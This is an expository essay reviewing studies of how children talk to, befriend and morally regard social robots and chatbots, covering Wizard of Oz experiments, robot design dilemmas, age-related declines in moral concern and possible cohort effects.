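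The most direct test is by Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* In a Wizard of Oz study, they invited 22 children aged 5 to 10 to chat with an animated character on a tablet. The character told the child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. The researchers made up the word so that no child could have learned it elsewhere. After some practice, the child talked to a second character, then to a parent and finally to a researcher, each of whom slowed down at some point without mentioning the word.

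All 22 children learned to use "bungo", and 14 used it the first time the character slowed down. Seventeen (77%) used it with the second character. Of the 19 children whose parents remembered to speak slowly, 13 (68%) used it, and 11 of 20 (55%) used it again when their parents spoke slowly at home. Only four of the 22 (18%) said it to the researcher. Most of the others waited politely for the researcher to finish a very slow question, though a few grinned or glanced at their parent.

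"Bungo" is in effect a command, and most children transferred it from a machine to their mother or father within the hour. They had said it to the characters matter-of-factly, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully and affectionately, and several parents described it as an inside joke. One girl beamed at her mother and told her "You're not a robot!" before trying the word. Hiniker and colleagues concluded that children pick up ways of speaking from machines quickly but are selective about where they use them.

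This is reassuring about the crudest form of carry-over, in which a child forgets who is a machine, but less reassuring about the boy and his robot. The children had only one short session, with a harmless word that their parents rewarded by speaking faster. They also held back with an unfamiliar adult, but children are usually on their best behaviour with strangers. Hiniker and colleagues note that people of all ages speak more bluntly to those of lower status. If obedient machines teach children to be domineering, the effect would probably appear first with a younger sibling or a timid classmate, and the experiment included neither. Hiniker cautioned in a University of Washington (2021) news article that talking to such agents might still subtly influence the language or tone that children use with other people.

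### The design dilemma

Kahn and colleagues saw two ways to build the boy's robot and disliked both. The first is to let children treat it as an object. Its designers would then have to assume that this behavior will not carry over to children's other relationships, and that the robot will not replace so much contact with other children that it interferes with learning reciprocity. The second is to have the robot protest, as Robovie did when it was put in the closet. But such a robot claims human qualities that, in their view, robots do not have and arguably never can.

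Kahn, Gary and Shen admitted they had no easy answer. Their one suggestion was to keep giving voice to the deepest kinds of human experience, such as love, music and sitting around a campfire at nightfall, and to judge robots against them. That may be wise, but an engineer still would not know what the robot should do when the boy orders it to play cards. Shen also declined to choose between the designs in Live Science's article on the study, *Robots Could Be Future Playmates for Kids*. Kahn said in a University of Washington news item that companies would choose whichever design made the most money, "not necessarily what's best for children".

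The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because a robot can refuse an order without claiming to have feelings. Players wait their turn in a board game without believing that the board has feelings. The boy's robot could follow a rule that the two of them take turns choosing the game, or do nothing until he says "please". Robovie's script combined a complaint about the rules of I Spy with one about hurt feelings, but a designer could keep only the complaint about the rules.

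Nishiwaki, Brščić and Kanda (2024), in *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse*, tested whether children would take notice of a robot that objects to being obstructed. Twenty-three Japanese children, aged 7 to 9, each spent four six-minute breaks in a room that a Robovie robot was patrolling. A student working with the researchers showed the child how to block the robot's path, asked the child to try it and then withdrew to a corner. In one break, the robot only repeated its request to move aside. In the others, it acted increasingly angry, by raging, sulking or lecturing the child about bullying.

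Left to themselves, the children blocked the robot an average of 4.65 times when it stayed calm and 2.91 times when it raged. Sulking and lecturing made no significant difference, and rage did not significantly reduce the total time they spent blocking it. Nine of the children described the raging robot as scary, and Nishiwaki and colleagues suspect that this is why rage made children block it less often. They also report that earlier attempts to stop abuse by making a robot seem pitiful or speak politely or emotionally had not worked well.

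So the most effective way for a robot to push back may teach children the least. A child who avoids a robot because it shouts has not learned to consider anyone else's wishes. Some of the children felt sorry for the robot, but one said that curiosity took priority, and 13 of the 23 said they were curious about its behaviour or amused by it. The experiment is an imperfect guide to how children would treat a robot at home, because an adult had encouraged them to misbehave and they did not know the robot. The boy might care more if a friend objected.

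### Telling children what the robot lacks

A third option is to let the robot be as sociable as its designers like and have an adult explain to children what it is. Early attempts were discouraging. MIT Media Lab's *Making new robot friends* describes a session in which researchers showed children how a person controlled a robot remotely and let them all try the controls. One boy then asked if he could teach the robot to make a paper aeroplane. When asked whether he meant the person controlling it, he said he meant the robot.

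Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot’s Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, suspected that explanations of a robot's machinery had addressed the wrong point. Children already accept that a robot can have a mind even if people build and control it, so learning how it works need not change their view of it. The researchers instead explained what the robot lacked psychologically, such as emotions and self-awareness.

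Researchers had 144 Dutch children, aged 8 to 9, spend about 12 minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times with remarks. Half of the children heard about the robot's limits, for example that the story had been put into its computer beforehand and that robots can only say what is in their computer. The other half heard unrelated remarks of the same length, such as that fairy tales often have dragons and witches in them. The robot said and did the same things for both groups. Afterwards, another researcher asked the children to rate statements about the robot from 1 to 5.

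| Average rating, out of five | Unrelated remarks | Told what the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot seems alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| It is humanlike | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| It is similar to me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Being with it feels like being with someone | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| I trust it | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| I feel close to it | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in closeness. Some of the children may have been repeating what an adult had told them 14 times, but a child trying to give the expected answer would presumably have lowered the closeness rating too. Honesty about the robot apparently need not make children feel less close to it, at least over 12 minutes.

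Telling children that a robot has no feelings might not prevent a master–servant relationship. Van Straten and colleagues did not measure how the children treated the robot or whether they ordered it about. The explanation could even make matters worse. In the Robovie study, half of the children's reasons for objecting to the robot being put in the closet concerned its welfare. Children who learn that a robot has no feelings lose that reason but still enjoy its company, and a likeable companion whose wishes don't count is much like a servant. However, some of the adolescents in Shen's experiment thought it was wrong to hit the robot even though they knew its emotions were programmed.

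## What growing up with robots may change, and the research the authors asked for

Adolescents and adults generally show robots less moral regard than younger children do. They may have outgrown the idea that people can wrong a robot. Or the difference may be a cohort effect, with older people rejecting the idea because they grew up without social robots. In that case, children who grow up with them may keep the idea for life. The answer matters for the research agenda that Kahn, Gary and Shen set out in 2013, because if children outgrow their moral concern for robots, their views at 9 are a poor guide to their views at 30.

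### Moral regard and age

The decline is steadiest for the robot dog AIBO. Shen reports that 86% of children aged 7 to 9 gave AIBO moral standing, compared with 76% at ages 10 to 12 and 64% at ages 13 to 15. Part of the decline could be due to older children worrying less about waste or angry parents, a possibility the AIBO questions did not rule out.

Severson's study of the robot dinosaur Pleo used the stricter moral-domain criteria and included 52 children and 26 adults. By these criteria, 42% of the 7-year-olds, 52% of the 10-year-olds and 12% of the adults (about three people) judged it a moral violation to hit Pleo. The difference between the adults and the 10-year-olds was statistically significant, but with so few participants, the difference between the adults and the 7-year-olds was not.

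For the humanoid Robovie, Kahn's group combined all the moral questions, including those about the closet and voting, into a scale from 0 to 14. The 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ significantly and together averaged 8.59. The 15-year-olds averaged 5.60, but few of them scored near that average. According to Shen, 47% scored very low, averaging 2.32, and the other 53% averaged 9.70. (The two group averages imply an overall average of about 6.2, so they cannot both be exact for this age group.) About half of the 15-year-olds therefore largely rejected Robovie's moral standing, while the rest accepted it about as much as younger children did.

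### Maturation or a cohort effect

Shen, whose own experiment also found less moral concern among adolescents, suggests several ways growing up could cause the decline. Adolescents may understand better than 8-year-olds that a robot's programming limits what it can suffer. They may also be better at weighing a vivid act, such as a blow to the head, against what they know about the robot. Or the robot in Shen's experiment may have been too simple to arouse their concern. If so, a more capable robot should narrow the age gap, but Robovie was far more capable, and about half of the 15-year-olds still gave it little moral standing.

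Severson raised the other possibility, that children who grow up with social robots might understand them "in unique ways that persist into adulthood". The adults who met Pleo, by contrast, had formed their ideas of what machines were like long before any machine behaved like a pet.

A study that tests everyone in the same year cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of when someone grew up. Someone aged 15 in 2012 was born in about 1997 and someone aged 9 in about 2003, so any difference between them could come from either. Following the same children for years would help, but robots and public attitudes to them would change in the meantime. Because age equals the current year minus the year of birth, nobody can vary one of the three while holding the other two constant.

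Researchers could partly solve this problem by starting with a new group of 9-year-olds every few years, following each group into adulthood and showing every group the same robot with the same script. If moral regard fell by a similar amount in every group, maturation would be the likely cause. If it fell less in the groups that had lived with robots more, a cohort effect would be more likely. Giving robots to randomly chosen families within each group would be better still, since parents who buy a robot probably differ from those who don't.

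Even without such a study, the evidence favours maturation as the explanation for the decline during childhood. The 9- and 15-year-olds who met Robovie were born only six years apart, and hardly any of either group can have grown up with a talking robot. Shen also points out that studies spanning more than a decade found the same decline with different robots. In Shen's experiment, experience with phones, robots and computers did not account for the age gap, though children mostly use such devices as tools, which may not be the kind of experience that matters.

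Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025), in *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, compared 415 children with 156 adults. In their first experiment, 116 children aged 4 to 13 heard stories in which a boy pushed someone called Drew to the ground or called him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a humanoid robot or a toy bear, depending on the group. The children said how much this hurt Drew and rated his capacity for thought (such as planning and remembering) and feeling (such as fear and hunger). The adults then answered the same questions online.

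| Average rating, from 0 to 3 | Boy | Robot | Toy bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much it hurt Drew: children | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| How much it hurt Drew: adults | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Capacity for thought: children | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Capacity for thought: adults | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Capacity for feeling: children | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Capacity for feeling: adults | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

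The adults still attributed a good deal of thinking to the robot. They differed from the children mainly in denying that it could feel, and they thought it no easier to hurt than a toy bear. The children's ratings call for some caution, because their rating of 2.04 for the bear suggests that many were playing along with the story. When Reinecke and colleagues counted only whether children said yes or no, the answers about harm did not differ significantly among the three victims.

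Another experiment, with 148 children aged 5 to 10, is more useful for separating maturation from a cohort effect. Each child judged whether it was okay to mistreat a boy, a robot and a bear. The older the children were, the more acceptable they found it to mistreat the robot compared with the boy, and the less feeling they attributed to the robot. Children of 5 and 10 belong to nearly the same generation, so a cohort effect seems unlikely to explain this.

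Reinecke and colleagues also tested whether children would give something up for a robot. Another 151 children each received four tokens, which they could exchange for a prize or give away, first to one recipient and then to others. Older children gave the robot fewer tokens relative to the boy, but the result was only just significant. Some children gave tokens to a rock, perhaps because an experimenter was watching. All four experiments relied on pictures and stories, so they are better evidence of how people regard the idea of a robot than of how they would treat one they knew.

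Even young children do not treat robots and people the same in every moral matter. *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives*, a study of preschoolers, reports that they judged humans and robots alike on following conventional rules. But they thought it more appropriate to save a badly behaved human than a badly behaved robot, though they made no such distinction when both had behaved well.

Adults still apply some moral concepts to robots. Shen describes an experiment in which 40 undergraduates lost $20 of prize money in a session with Robovie, and 65% held the robot at least partly accountable. Blaming a robot is different from thinking that you can wrong it, and Gary (2014), in *Adults’ Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness*, came closer to studying the latter. After watching a video of Robovie and a person working together, adults were willing to say that Robovie could be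 in an unfair situation, but not that it could experience unfairness. So people may stop believing that robots feel and still make some moral judgments about them.

Growing up with robots could still change this adult view. If most of the childhood decline comes from learning that robots don't feel, people raised with robots will probably learn it too. But they might draw different conclusions from it, like the adolescents who told Shen that programmed feelings still count.

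### The case for studying robots that do not exist yet

Kahn, Gary and Shen asked their field to recognise the exponential growth of technology in children's lives and to be "future oriented". Their companion essay from the same year, *Social and Moral Relationships with Robots*, links this growth in its subtitle to "genetic epistemology", Piaget's name for the study of how knowledge develops. If new technology leads children to build new concepts, findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

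There is also a practical reason to start early. If psychologists wait until robots are common and then follow children from age 5 to 20, the full results will come too late to influence the robots those children grew up with. Kahn warned in the University of Washington news item that robot nannies might end up "dumbing down relationships and stunting the emotional and intellectual growth of children".

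The Wizard of Oz method makes such research possible because hidden operators can supply abilities that engineers have not yet built. Okita (2012), in *Playdates with robots*, explains that a robot at the time had full control of its own speech and gestures but often misinterpreted those of its human partner. One misreading could set off a chain of wrong responses that ruined the experiment.

Shen objects that no robot of the time could do what Robovie appeared to do, and that none might for years. The children's answers therefore showed how they might relate to a possible robot, but not how they regarded the robots then on sale. Kahn's group could reply that this was the purpose of the study, but that reply holds only if they guessed correctly what future robots would be like. Their guess included a robot that complains of hurt feelings, which a manufacturer might never choose to sell.

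The method also has a limitation that better guesses would not remove. It lets researchers simulate a future robot, but they can only test it with present-day children. The 9-year-olds who met Robovie had not spent their early years with robots, and any cohort effect would come from those years. Future children may also know more about how such machines work, which could matter because Gary found that adults credited Robovie with less agency when they believed someone was controlling it remotely.

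### What reached children

In 2012, Kahn and colleagues had "little doubt" that humanoid robots would become part of everyday social life, perhaps as tutors, day-care assistants or maids. Falling prices seemed to support this prediction. Gary noted that service robots cost 80% less in 2006 than in 1990. Shen reported that the humanoid Nao went on public sale in 2011 at about half its earlier price of $15,999. In June 2015, the first 1,000 units of Pepper, a humanoid designed to live with families, sold out in Japan within a minute at about $1,600 each. Simpler humanoids for children cost a few hundred dollars. Shen concluded that long-term relationships between children and robots were imminent.

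Robots did reach some children, but the business proved difficult. SoftBank stopped making Pepper in 2020, and Embodied, which made a companion robot for children called Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, gave the public a machine that could hold a fluent conversation without a hidden operator, and children could use it on devices that many families already had. Kahn, Gary and Shen were right in 2013 that children would soon have machines to talk to, but they expected those machines to have bodies, and the ones that spread fastest were chatbots without them.

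Some later research helps to explain the age pattern. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) ran three studies with a total of 287 children aged 6 to 9 to test how children respond to different kinds of robot mind. In the first, 95 children saw pictures of four Nao robots that differed only in colour. The researchers said that one could understand and remember things, one could feel emotions such as love, one could feel bodily states such as hunger and pain, and one could do none of these things.

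The children wanted to be friends with the three robots that had some kind of mind (averages of 2.17 to 2.38 on a scale from 0 to 3) more than with the one that had none (1.19). They rated the emotional robot the nicest. Children aged 8 and older were also more eager to learn from the robot that could understand things than from the one with bodily feelings, but younger children were not. In a later study, children trusted the robot that could understand things over the emotional one on factual matters but not on social ones.

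Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi told the children what each robot could do, so their results don't show what children would conclude from a robot's behaviour. The results do suggest that older children are more discriminating about robots as well as more sceptical. Between 6 and 9, children increasingly consider what kind of mind a robot has before deciding what it is good for. The older children in Reinecke's study made a similar distinction when they denied more readily that the robot could feel than that it could think.

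Chatbots need to be considered separately from robots. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 using chatbots built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. They excluded chatbots that followed fixed scripts or were secretly operated by a person. The field is very new, with one of the studies published in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 19 in 2025.

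In 20 of the 35 studies, children formed a social tie with the chatbot. Some treated it as a teacher or a teammate in a game, and others as a close friend or a parental figure. Friendships appeared from early childhood through adolescence, while romantic ties appeared only among adolescents. Some children confided secrets, family conflicts or even suicidal thoughts, because the chatbot would not judge them as a person might. Many regarded it as both a friend and a machine, much as Kahn's group had found with robots.

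These counts show how many studies reported a given kind of relationship, not how many children had one. Jayathilake and Ma also looked specifically for signs that children treated chatbots as human. Most of the studies were short, often a single session, and few included children under 6.

The review does not confirm the claims about robots. A child may tell a chatbot a secret without thinking that it is possible to wrong the chatbot, and in Shen's experiment children showed much less moral concern for a character on a phone than for the same character with a body. Reinecke and colleagues likewise warn that their findings may not extend to chatbots. But chatbots and robots may become harder to distinguish, because some chatbots in the review already spoke through sock puppets and other physical objects.

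Chatbots offer an earlier chance to look for a cohort effect. A child born when ChatGPT came out turned four in late 2026 and will be 15 in 2037. Psychologists who interview today's 15-year-olds about chatbots, and record the exact questions and materials they used, will be able to compare the answers with those of 15-year-olds in 2037.
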